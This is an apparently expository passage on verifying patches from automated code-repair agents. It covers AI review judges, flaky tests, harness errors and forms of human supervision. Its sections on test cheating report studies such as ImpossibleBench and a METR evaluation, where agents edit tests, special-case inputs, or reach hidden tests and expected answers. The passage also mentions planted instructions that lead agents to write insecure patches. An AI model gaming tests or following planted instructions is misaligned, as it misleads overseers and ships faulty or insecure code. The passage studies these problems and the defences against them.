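Many projects on GitHub use AI judges that comment on pull requests without deciding whether to merge them. Estimates of how many of these comments developers act on depend heavily on how researchers count.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 popular Python projects. About 71 percent were marked as resolved, but a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, for example to dismiss a bad one. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 received a reply. In a sample of 470 of those discussions, the most common reasons for leaving a comment unresolved were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the developer had chosen the design on purpose. Including a ready-made code change was the best predictor that a comment would be resolved,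 and developers were less likely to act on long, complex comments.

A stricter method is to count only the comments that lead to code changes. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, cite a large analysis in which developers addressed 60 percent of human comments but only 0.9 to 19.2 percent of comments from review agents. Such counts still depend on how researchers define adoption. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) treats a suggestion as adopted if a later commit changes the same line, although the developer may have changed it for another reason.

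Chowdhury and colleagues studied what happened to coding agents' pull requests that had received comments but no formal approval or rejection. Of the 281 that only review agents had commented on, 127 (45.2 percent) were merged, compared with 804 of the 1,176 (68.4 percent) that only people had commented on. Developers closed 34.9 percent of those with only agent comments without merging them, compared with 21.6 percent of those with only human comments.

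The abandoned pull requests might have been abandoned even with human review. People are more likely to comment on changes they want, and a pull request that gets only automatic comments may have no interested maintainer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) adds that studies using the same dataset have reached opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on the agents and projects they included.

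Chowdhury and colleagues attribute part of the gap to noise. They searched the comments on the 98 abandoned pull requests in the first group for terms related to crashes, security, performance and similar problems. In 60.2 percent of these pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments contained any such terms. But they did not analyse the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. The keyword method is also crude, and might well count a comment on Patch A such as "12 items now get only two pages" as noise. The bot that commented on the most abandoned pull requests, 36 of the 98, was GitHub's security scanner, which is a different kind of tool from a general AI reviewer.

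Vendors report much better results. Qodo, which sells a review agent, reported from a 2025 survey of 609 developers that 80 percent of pull requests received no human comments when a review agent was in use. This figure is self-reported, and a lack of human comments doesn't show that the agent found the faults.

### Why a second check helps less than it seems

A second AI judge can catch wrong patches that the first misses, but it helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge misses 20 percent of wrong patches. If their mistakes are independent, the second also misses 20 percent of what the first missed, so together they miss 4 percent. If the second instead misses 80 percent of what the first missed, together they miss 16 percent.

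The next table applies these rates to 100 wrong and 100 correct patches. It also assumes that each check rejects 10 percent of the correct patches, independently of the other.

| | One check | Two independent checks | Two checks that share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches accepted | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Correct patches accepted | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| Precision | 82% | 95% | 84% |

When the two checks share mistakes, adding the second removes nine correct patches and improves precision by only about two points. Tested alone, the second check looks as good as the first because it also misses 20 of the 100 wrong patches: 16 of the 20 that the first missed and 4 of the 80 that the first caught. The overlap shows up only when someone runs both checks on the same wrong patches and counts how many pass both.

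Judges might share mistakes for several reasons. Some faults are hard for any reader to see. Two judges may lack the same information, such as a requirement that nobody wrote down. A judge may also repeat the patch's own error, as happened at Google. An agent was supposed to remove the decimals from amounts in one case described in a bug report, but its patch removed them everywhere. The fix specification named the right function but did not limit the change to that case, so the judge accepted the patch. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written the patch, the specification and the verdict.

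### Different models, running code and proofs

Google's two filters seem to make fairly independent mistakes. If they were fully independent, their effects on the odds of a correct patch would multiply. The first filter alone raised the share of correct patches from 11 to 21 percent, a factor of 2.1 in the odds. The second alone, at its strictest, raised it from 11 to 29 percent, a factor of 3.2. Together they should give about 46 percent, and the actual figure was 53 percent, though for only 12 bugs. At the two milder settings, the same calculation gives 36 and 29 percent, and the actual figures were 35 and 29. The comparison is rough because these are averages over bugs.

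The two filters used different models, and the first was given only the report, while the second was shown the patch. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that showing a model a patch makes it more likely to judge that the patch works. The trial can't separate this effect from the effect of using different models. Wu and colleagues doubt that models with different names are necessarily independent. They propose keeping the candidate patches fixed and adding one kind of check at a time.

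Running code gives a judge information that it can't get by reading, but a good test may leave the judge with only the patches that are hardest to assess. At Google, the strictest cut-off multiplied the odds of a correct patch by about 2.5 when the patches had passed only the build and regression tests. It multiplied the odds by about 1.6 for patches to sanitizer faults, which had already passed a true reproduction test. Some of this difference may be due to the different kinds of bugs in the two sets. For data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once, the judge was slightly worse than the reproduction test alone. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a patch can stop the race by making one part wait for the other, but slow the program more than a developer would accept.

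SpecRover shows a similar overlap between an AI judge and tests. Without the regression tests, its precision fell only from 50.0 to 48.3 percent.

Two checks that run code can still find different faults. Wu and colleagues report a comparison of two test generators, DiffTGen and Randoop, on 189 patches. DiffTGen flagged 27 patches and Randoop flagged 31, but only 7 patches were flagged by both. If about 120 of the patches were wrong, we would expect that much overlap by chance. However, DiffTGen compares each patch with the developer's fix, which a live pipeline doesn't have.

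A formal proof covers every input at once. For `page_count`, the shop's requirements become two conditions on the number of pages *p*. Every item has a place if *p* × size ≥ items, and no page is empty if (*p* − 1) × size < items. Patch B divides items + size − 1 by size and drops the remainder, so

*p* × size ≤ items + size − 1 < (*p* + 1) × size

Subtracting size from each part gives (*p* − 1) × size ≤ items − 1 < *p* × size. The left half implies the second condition, and for whole numbers the right half is equivalent to the first. So Patch B is correct for any number of items and any page size of at least 1. Patch A fails the first condition with 12 items, because 2 × 5 is only 10.

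A program that checks proofs won't overlook a case as a language model might, but it can check only the conditions it receives. If a model wrote those conditions from the customer's complaint about a blank page, it might include only the second one. Patch A satisfies that condition for every input, so the checker would accept a valid proof that Patch A is correct. Roychoudhury lists proofs of automatically generated code as a research direction, with a project that began in 2026. Even if agents learn to write the proofs, a person who knows what the shop needs will have to check the conditions.

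## Protecting the test run from errors and manipulation

A test verdict depends on the test harness as well as the test. The harness is the software that sets up the environment, runs the tests and records the verdict. It has to start the right version of the program, run every test on its list and read the results correctly. A mistake in any of these steps can turn a failure into a pass.

A test harness can easily mistake a test that never finished for one that passed. A project's test tool may skip a test when something the test needs, such as a database, is missing. If the harness counts only failures, ten skipped tests look the same as ten passes. When the harness stops a test that has run too long, the log contains no failed assertion, so a carelessly written harness may also record a pass. Wu and colleagues therefore want harnesses to keep the names of the tests they collected, a separate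 result for each one, and the logs.

A harness can also misread the log of a complete run. SWE-bench extracts test results from each project's log with a parser that averages about 23 lines of code. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that these parsers often got test names wrong. For some tests, Django prints the name on one line and a description followed by "ok" on the next. The parser mistook the description for the name, so SWE-bench's records included a test called "Regression for #9362". The same parsers produced the lists of tests that a patch must pass, and 54 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had errors in their lists. If a test is missing from the list, its failure doesn't affect the verdict.

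After Yu, Zhu and colleagues repaired the parsers and the lists, they found that 79 patches recorded as passes on SWE-bench Verified were wrong, as were 64 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set that shares some of the same tasks. They also wrote new tests, which exposed 92 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified. Judging by their totals, only two of those 92 were among the 79 found through the repairs, so the new tests alone would have missed nearly all of the 79.

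### Tests that fail by chance

Flaky tests can fail even when nobody has changed the code, often because they depend on timing, memory or a network connection. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google bases Chrome. A test that printed a very large image timed out after 31 seconds, then passed in 15 seconds when the harness ran it again. The test used so much graphics memory that it sometimes crashed the process.

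Even very rare spurious failures add up in a large set of tests. Suppose a project has 1,000 tests, and each fails spuriously once in 1,000 runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that a sound patch passes all 1,000 tests is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent.

A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code. If it fails on a correct patch, an agent that trusts the result may rewrite the patch. If it happens to fail on the old code and pass on the patched code, it satisfies the fail-to-pass rule even though it has nothing to do with the fault.

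In practice, flaky tests often fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and Kapfhammer, 2025) found that 75 percent of the 810 flaky tests it studied belonged to clusters that tended to fail at the same time, averaging 13.5 tests each. If the 1,000 tests always failed in groups of ten, a sound patch would fail only 9.5 percent of the time, but it would fail ten tests at once, which looks much more like a real fault.

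### What reruns and quarantine cost

The usual remedy is to rerun the tests that failed. In the example with independent failures, rerunning each failed test once cuts the rejection rate for sound patches from 63 percent to about 0.1 percent, because a sound patch is then rejected only if the same test fails twice. A rerun helps less when the cause of the failure persists, as it does in a network outage.

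Reruns can delay a patch considerably. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, collected almost 4.9 million builds (automatic runs of a project's checks) from 1,960 open-source Java projects in 2023 and 2024. Developers reran about 1 percent of them because they doubted the result, and 68 percent of these reruns changed the outcome. The median time from the start of the first run to the end of the last was two hours, compared with two minutes for builds that nobody reran. Much of that time may have passed before someone noticed the failure and started the rerun, a delay that an automatic pipeline would avoid.

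Estimates of the total cost of flaky tests depend on whether they include developers' time. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) cites a company that spent 2 to 16 percent of its testing budget on rerunning flaky tests. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites an industrial study in which flaky tests took up at least 2.5 percent of developers' productive time, while the cost of reruns was negligible by comparison.

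Reruns also let real faults through. Chromium's harness reruns a failing test up to five times, and a single pass unblocks the build. Suppose a patch introduces a fault that makes a test fail half the time, perhaps because two parts of the program sometimes change the same data at once. The harness stops this patch only if all six runs fail, and the chance of that is 1 in 64.

Another remedy is quarantine, which stops an unreliable, or "flaky", test from blocking patches. GitLab and Atlassian both run platforms for storing and testing code. GitLab's *Flaky tests* refers engineers to a separate quarantine procedure, and Atlassian's *Introducing Flaky Test Detection in Bitbucket Tests* describes an automatic version. Quarantine spares developers many false alarms, but a flaky test can still find real faults. Haben and colleagues found that in 10,000 Chromium builds, tests that were flaky at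 some point revealed more than a third of all regression faults. They also tried software that predicts which tests are flaky. Real faults cause only a small share of all failures, so the predictions could be 99.2 percent precise even though following them would have meant dismissing about 76 percent of the failures that real faults had caused.

Quarantine can cause a smaller loss of fault detection than this. Haben and colleagues cite a system at Apple that scored tests by how erratic their past results had been. It reduced flakiness by 44 percent and lost less than 1 percent of fault detection.

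When a test that may be flaky fails on a patch, a pipeline can run it many times on both the old and the patched code. If it fails about 30 times in 100 on each, the patch probably didn't cause the failure. Rare failures require far more runs. A test that fails once in 1,000 runs on average must be run about 3,000 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) used 10,000 runs and still warns that it may have missed some flaky tests.

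The lasting solution is to repair the test, and agents can help with that too. *FlakyGuard* (2025) describes a tool that repairs flaky tests automatically. Of 19 developers surveyed about it, eight estimated that each repair saved them at least a day. These are their own guesses, but even a fraction of a day is enough time for many reruns.

### When the patched program runs its own tests

Errors in the test harness do more damage when software is searching for a patch, because the search keeps whatever the harness accepts. In a 2012 trial, for example, GenProg was reported to have repaired 55 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues reran the published patches for *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the patches gave the right output on the tests that GenProg had used to accept them.

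Many of the bad patches were for PHP's interpreter, the program that runs PHP code. PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran it on the patched interpreter instead of a working copy, so a bad patch could break the script that was supposed to check it. The harness also ignored the part of the status code a program returns when it ends that records a crash. If the patched interpreter crashed while running the script, the harness accepted the patch. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches actually passed the tests.

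Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, an image library, 73 checked only that the program reported a normal exit, not that it had produced the right image. GenProg's harness accepted 155 libtiff patches, and 137 of them gave wrong output.

Qi and colleagues concluded that GenProg had correctly repaired only 2 of the trial's 105 defects. They fixed the harness, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It found 13 new patches, all incorrect. After they added tests that exposed those too, it found no patches.

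### Agents that satisfy the test instead of the task

GenProg found gaps in its tests by blind search, whereas coding agents can exploit a test even when their instructions forbid it. They may edit the test, write code that recognises the test's input, or find the expected answer somewhere they should not look, as some agents did in the security trials by Le, Shi and Xing. In the shop example, an agent could write a patch that returns 2 for exactly 10 items and uses the faulty formula for everything else. This patch would pass both of the shop's tests. It would also pass the combined test that caught Patch A, because the faulty formula handles 12 items correctly. But customers with 15 or 20 items would still see a blank page.

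Patches that cheat the tests are hard to count in ordinary work, because the harness records the same pass for an honest fix. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. It altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified so that they contradicted the task descriptions. One version changed a single expected value, and another added an assertion that conflicted with an existing one. The agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the agent had violated its instructions.

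GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks with one changed value and 54 percent of those with conflicting assertions. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent of the tasks with conflicting assertions. Cheating was much less common on 103 short programming exercises, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 percent of the versions with one changed value. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models cheated in a wider range of ways. Agents also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, which suggests that they were not simply giving up on hard problems.

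These rates do not show how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists. Some of the passes may also be mistakes rather than cheating. In one case, the altered test required Django to prefer an outdated setting over its replacement. The agent complied and justified this as backward compatibility, or keeping old settings working. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

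Newer models still cheat. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some attempts, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or found source code that revealed the expected answer. METR was trying to measure Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depends greatly on how METR scores the attempts in which Sol cheated.

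| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. Based on other benchmarks, METR believes that Sol's abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models, so the highest figure probably reflects cheating more than skill. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, and the finding is unfavorable to OpenAI.

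METR warns that a later model with a lower rate of detected cheating might simply have learned to avoid detection.

### Instructions planted by outsiders

A repair agent reads bug reports, comments and code that strangers may have written, and a language model cannot reliably separate the text it should work on from instructions it should follow. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2025 studies in which hostile input led agents to write patches that passed functional tests but contained security flaws. Better tests of the reported fault would not reveal these flaws, because the patch may well repair that fault. The operator can limit the damage by keeping passwords and release permissions away from any agent that reads untrusted text, and by having someone check patches for changes unrelated to the fault. GitHub also holds back automatic builds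 of first-time contributors' code until a maintainer approves them. In Ge and Zhang's data, this approval took a median of 1.5 hours and an average of 20 hours.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to deny the agent permission to change the existing tests. When Zhong and colleagues did this, agents still solved the ordinary tasks about as well as before. The restriction worked especially well on Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, but it cannot stop a patch that treats 10 items as a special case. It also prevents the agent from correcting tests that require the old, faulty behaviour, so a person would have to update those.

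Withholding the tests altogether reduced cheating to almost zero, since an agent can't tailor its code to inputs it has never seen. But agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. One compromise is to show the agent some tests and keep others for the final run. Someone then has to write the withheld tests and keep their results from the agent.

For some programs, the harness can generate new tests itself. The shop's two conditions for a correct page count are easy to check for any list length, so the harness could try thousands of random lengths in the final run, and the patch with the special case would almost certainly fail. This works only when someone can state the requirement as a rule the harness can check.

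The final run should take place on a separate, clean machine. The pipeline takes only the patch from the agent's workspace, applies it to a fresh copy of the old code, restores the trusted tests and runs them. Any other changes the agent made, such as to a setting or a testing tool, don't carry over. The program that records the verdict should also run outside the patched software, or the PHP problem could return. The main drawback is the need for another build. In Ge and Zhang's projects, an ordinary build used a median of two minutes of computing time and an average of about 18 minutes. The pipeline also has to handle patches that legitimately add a library or update a test, because a fresh copy of the old environment won't include those changes.

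Cutting off the network during repair prevents an agent from looking up an existing fix or sending private code elsewhere. During the final run, it also removes a common source of flaky failures. Ge and Zhang found that network problems and trouble fetching libraries were among the most frequent causes of these failures. However, someone has to download the libraries in advance and provide substitutes for any outside services the tests use. The agent also can't read current documentation, as a developer normally would.

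If agents are allowed to edit tests, the pipeline should flag every change to a test file or to any file that determines which tests run. Many flags will be false alarms, because a good fix usually comes with a new test. Reviewers can save time by checking deleted tests and changed expected values first, since these can hide a failure. Added tests are less urgent. Reviewers can spot a change from 2 to 3 in the shop's test for 10 items in a few seconds if the pipeline flags it.

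Full logs allow someone to investigate a suspicious pass later. They are easy to store but take a lot of work to read, and AI judges can only partly replace human reviewers. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to look for cheating in the records of agents that had passed impossible tasks. The models caught 86 to 89 percent of the cases on the short exercises but only 42 to 65 percent on the tasks from SWE-bench. One of them accepted an agent's excuse about backward compatibility.

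Better instructions take almost no effort to add, but their effect varies. The table shows the share of impossible tasks with conflicting assertions that agents passed before and after two changes: stricter instructions and an option to stop and ask for a person.

| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short exercises | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 66% | 54% |
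| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench tasks | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for a person | o3, SWE-bench tasks | 49% | 12% |

On the larger tasks, telling the agent to stop and explain a faulty test helped only a little. Giving it a formal way to end the task and hand it to a person helped OpenAI's models a great deal, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. This option slightly reduced success on ordinary tasks, presumably because agents sometimes gave up on ones they could have solved. Each handover also needs someone to decide whether the test or the description is wrong, and the fault remains in the software until they do.

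## Where people make the decisions in pipelines now in use

Whoever runs a repair pipeline has to decide which patches a person will review, and whether the review happens before or after merging. Most pipelines use one or more of four forms of supervision.

### Four forms of supervision

In the strictest form of oversight, a person approves every patch. Reviewers see each change and its test results before it is merged, and can block it. They can still miss faults that the tests don't catch, such as the one in Patch A if nobody thinks to try 12 items. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company. One recalled an AI-written change that solved its problem but would have damaged the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. Approving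 every patch also takes the most reviewing time.

A project can instead require approval only for risky kinds of change. A rule sorts the patches, usually by the files they touch, and a person sees and can stop only those marked as risky, so reviewers miss any fault in the rest. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a software security non-profit, recommends naming required reviewers for sensitive files such as build settings and deployment scripts. It also warns that agents routinely edit files outside their task, and that reviewers who concentrate on the requested change overlook these edits. The rule should therefore be based on what the agent changed rather than on its task, because an agent asked to correct a comment may also have edited the list of libraries.

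When a team audits patches after merging, a person reads a random sample of them. The auditor can't stop a patch before it is merged, but can undo it and halt the pipeline if the sample looks bad. If the team audits one merge in ten, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody will read a given faulty patch.

In the loosest form of oversight, people set the rules and handle exceptions. They see some overall figures and the cases that the pipeline can't settle, such as a test that contradicts the bug report. They can block the patches in those cases, or block a whole kind of change by altering a rule. They will miss any faulty patch that satisfies the rules.

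### Four changes to the shop

Suppose the shop's agent proposes four changes on the same day. The first corrects a comment, which is a note in the code that the program ignores. The second is a minor dependency update, which moves the shop from version 4.2 to 4.3 of an outside library that formats dates. The third is Patch A for `page_count`, and the fourth changes the login check. Customers had complained that they couldn't log in when the password server was slow, so the agent's patch queries the server twice and, if it gets no answer, lets the customer in. The tests try a right password, a wrong password, and a right password with a slow server, and they all pass.

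| | Comment | Dependency update | `page_count` (Patch A) | Login check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every patch | A person reads it in seconds | A person sees the new version number, but not the library's new code | A person may think of 12 items | A person may try a wrong password with a slow server |
| Approve risky classes | Merges unread | Merges unread unless the rule covers libraries | Merges unread | A person reads it before merging |
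| Audit one merge in ten | Probably nobody reads it | Probably nobody reads it | Probably nobody reads it, and an auditor comes after products have vanished | Probably nobody reads it, and an auditor comes after strangers could log in |
| Set rules, handle exceptions | Merges | Merges if the new version has no known flaws | Merges unless a rule checks that every item has a page | Merges unless a rule sends login changes to a person |

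Changes to code comments are the best candidates for merging without anyone reading them, though they aren't entirely harmless. Comments don't affect how the program runs, but the next agent to work on the file will read them, and an outsider could hide instructions there. *AutoCodeRover* (Mirchev, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair agent that replaces every comment with a meaningless placeholder before the model sees the file, then restores the comments afterwards. A rule could let the team's own comments through and hold back those from outsiders.

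A reviewer's approval adds little to a dependency update, because the reviewer sees only a changed version number and not the new code in the library. Automatic checks are more informative. OWASP recommends comparing library versions with public lists of known flaws and blocking packages younger than a set age. Occasional audits can show whether these checks work.

Few teams would class a page-count function as risky, so a pipeline in which people review only risky classes of code would let Patch A through. Until a team knows how well the agent handles ordinary code, it makes sense for people to approve such patches one by one. Automatic checks of this function on random list lengths would also catch the error.

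The login check needs approval before merging because an attacker who discovers the fault could overload the password server and enter any account. Withdrawing the patch later would not recover stolen data. In its guidance to developers, Defra, the UK's environment ministry, requires a second reviewer for security-critical code and wants a human approval step between a model and anything that merges code.

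### What a clean audit supports

A random audit can also estimate how often the pipeline merges faulty patches. If a share *p* of all merged patches are faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who finds no faults can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5 percent. The limit is where

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

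Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 random audits find no faults, the team can claim a fault rate below 1 percent. Claiming a rate below 0.1 percent would take 3,000 clean audits. One fault among 300 audits raises the limit to about 1.6 percent.

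Wang, Basque and colleagues cite a review time of 16 minutes for a security patch, so 300 audits would take 80 hours. The result may still be less reassuring than it sounds, because a team that merges 50 patches a week merges 2,600 a year, and nearly 26 of those would be faulty at a fault rate just under 1 percent.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who finds only half of them needs 600 clean audits to support the same claim. The sample must also be random, so the formula doesn't apply if the auditor picks short or interesting patches.

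The pipeline also has to stay the same during the audits. If the team audits five of its 50 merges each week, it needs 60 weeks to reach 300 audits, and by then it has probably replaced the model. Audits of the old model's patches are weak evidence about the new model's, so it would make sense to audit more merges after each change of model.

A rare kind of change can also have a much higher fault rate than the overall rate suggests. If one merge in 100 touches the login code, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. The rule of three is too rough for a sample that small, but by the exact formula, three clean audits are compatible with a fault rate as high as 63 percent. Auditing can therefore justify merging changes to comments and routine fixes unread long before it can justify merging changes to login checks unread.

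### Google's CodeMender

A developer has to approve every patch that CodeMender, Google's security agent, writes before it reaches the code repository. According to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches*, the agent scans the code for flaws, then writes an exploit (an input or program that takes advantage of a flaw) and runs it in an isolated environment to confirm that the flaw is real. It then writes a patch, and an AI judge checks for damage to the rest of the program before the developer receives the changed lines.

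The exploit saves the developer from reading patches for flaws that don't exist. It can't show that the patch is right, so the judge and then the developer must check that. Google DeepMind (2025) described the judge as a tool that compares the old code with the new to look for unwanted changes. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* compares such critique agents to peer reviewers. In CodeMender, however, a human still reviews the patch after they do.

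According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, CodeMender added 72 security fixes to major open-source projects under human oversight during its research phase. The figure comes from Google and counts only accepted fixes, so calculating an acceptance rate would also require the number that Google's staff or the projects' maintainers rejected.

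Google now also sells CodeMender as part of a larger security platform, AI Threat Defense. Help Net Security's *Google AI Threat Defense targets attackers using AI to find flaws faster* (2026) reports that Google calls the arrangement "autonomy under human supervision". The platform generates tests for each fix and records which model wrote it and when. The Decoder's *Google Cloud responds to AI-accelerated cyberattacks* notes that it is still unclear how reliable these patches are in live systems.

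Google also uses a system built on its Gemini models to find, sort and patch security flaws in Chrome, which it describes in *Stronger with every update* (2026). Some agents draft fixes, others review the drafts against the project's standards, and others write tests, according to Android Authority's *Google is rebuilding Chrome security using AI to catch hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). Google says it fixed 1,072 security bugs in two successive versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 combined. That figure covers the whole operation, so outsiders can't work out from it how many of the agents' drafts were good enough to use.

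### GitHub, Meta and SonarQube

GitHub's Agentic Autofix repairs flaws that security scanners have flagged. After changing the code, the agent reruns the scanner and the project's tests, and the customer decides whether to merge the patch. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, an interviewer asks Marcelo Oliveira, a GitHub vice president, what happens when an agent opens 2,000 pull requests overnight. He says customers can group the fixes into campaigns and set their own pace. He also advises them to remove duplicate and mistaken alerts first, then rank the rest by whether attackers can reach the flaw and how much the affected system matters. A person would then decide which flaws to repair as well as which patches to merge.

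GitHub reports that customers using the previous version of the tool, which only suggested changes, cleared old security alerts at four times the rate of people working without it. This figure is based on the number of alerts cleared, and a patch can clear a scanner's alert while breaking something else.

Meta's figures for its test-repair agent are more useful because they cover both accepted and unaccepted patches. Engineers merged 31.5 percent of the fixes they reviewed, or about a quarter of all the fixes the agent generated. These are also company figures. They come from a three-month trial described in 2025, so a current model might well do better.

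A fix can be useful even if it isn't merged. Maddila and colleagues report that engineers sometimes used a partly correct patch as the starting point for their own. The engineers also complained that it was often hard to find an expert to review the agent's work. A fix may involve code that neither the engineer whose change broke the test nor the test's author knows well.

Meta's AI judge removed some patches before any engineer saw them. The team tuned the judge on patches that engineers had labelled by hand. Of those the judge classified as inappropriate, engineers had given 86.7 percent the same label. The other 13.3 percent were acceptable, but the judge would have removed them before a reviewer could see them.

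Mirchev and colleagues' agent works on a smaller scale, within a single pull request. It builds on AutoCodeRover, a research system from the National University of Singapore, and repairs problems reported by SonarQube, a static analysis tool that can flag issues ranging from unused variables to security flaws. When a pull request fails SonarQube's checks, the agent divides the problems into groups, repairs each group separately and merges the patches. It then runs SonarQube again to check whether the problems are gone and whether new ones have appeared. The developer receives the patches as suggestions or as a separate pull request, with an explanation for each changed block of code.

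Only the author of the original pull request can commit the agent's changes. This makes it clear who accepted them, but the author may be checking patches to code they wrote minutes earlier, and may overlook the same problems again. A project can make up for this by having someone else review the whole pull request. The agent's own check also covers only what SonarQube can detect. SonarQube doesn't check code against the shop's requirements, so it would have no basis for flagging Patch A.

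In a demonstration on Mozilla's PDF reader, the agent took 10 minutes to deal with problems that SonarQube estimated would take a developer 91 minutes. Mirchev and colleagues conclude that the agent saved an hour and a half and left only a quick review. But the 91 minutes is SonarQube's standard estimate, and nobody timed a developer doing the same work. One customer reported that the agent had cut its backlog by about 1,250 hours of estimated repair work, or roughly 4 percent. Several members of the team worked for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, so these are also company claims.

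Google's Passerine is another agent that repairs faults in a company's own code. Mirchev and colleagues cite it as evidence that a minimal agent can resolve many real issues at Google. This is evidence of the agent's ability but not of how people supervise it, since a capable agent can run under any of the four forms of supervision.

### What the reviewer should receive

A person who approves a patch needs evidence that they can check quickly. After their interviews, Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at the same company, where the researchers also worked. Of those who answered the question, 40 percent said that pull requests had lacked evidence of adequate testing at least half the time over the previous six weeks. Thirty-four percent said that poor explanations had taken up extra time at least that often.

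In a survey of developers at one company, equal shares said that missing test evidence had become more common and less common since their colleagues began writing code with AI. Forty-seven percent said that descriptions of changes lacked context less often than before, while 20 percent said more often. But 49 percent said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change when asked, compared with 26 percent who said less often. These are impressions, and only about 9 percent of the people invited took part, but they suggest that a clear description is no longer good evidence that the author understands the patch.

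A reviewer should therefore receive at least four things:

- **The failing and passing runs.** The logs of the reproduction test on the old and the patched code should come from the test harness, since an agent's summary of its own tests may be wrong.
- **The changed tests.** Besides deleted tests and weakened checks, OWASP wants reviewers to look for stand-ins that replace part of the program during a test, so that the real code never runs.
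- **The diagnosis.** The agent should name the cause of the fault and explain how the patch removes it, so that the reviewer can compare this with the code.
- **What nobody checked.** This includes skipped tests, changed lines that no test ran, and inputs outside the range that the tests tried.

For Patch A, the reviewer would see that the test with 10 items gave 3 pages before the change and gives 2 after it. No existing test has changed. The diagnosis correctly states that the function adds a page even when the last one is full, but the patch never adds a page, and a reviewer who compares the diagnosis with the patch might notice. The last item would be that no test requires an exact page count for any length other than 10. A reviewer who reads that will probably try another length.

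An agent can't list the cases it failed to think of, so software should compile as much as possible of the list of what wasn't tested. A test harness can record which tests it skipped and which lines of code the other tests ran. It can't detect that a shop's owner cares about empty lists, but a short list of tested inputs makes such gaps easier for a person to spot.

Mirchev and colleagues found that developers faced with more than ten problems could feel overwhelmed, so the team grouped the patches by problem and hid the detailed explanations until a developer opened them. OWASP warns against approving a patch from its summary alone. Reviewers still have to read the code, and the evidence supplied with a patch should help them decide where to look.

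### The dispute over removing human review

At StrongDM, a security software company, one team's rules forbid people to write or review code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's technology chief, explains how he and two colleagues began working this way in July 2025. People supply specifications and examples of what the software should do, and agents write and revise the code until it performs well enough. Willison (2026), an outside developer who had seen a demonstration, links this to the "dark factory", where machines work with the lights off because nobody is there.

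McCarthy's team found early on that tests alone were not enough. Agents took shortcuts, such as writing `return true` to pass a narrow test, and they could rewrite a test stored beside the code. The team therefore replaced tests with scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. It often keeps these scenarios where the agents can't change them. A language model judges the results, and the team measures what it calls satisfaction, the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user.

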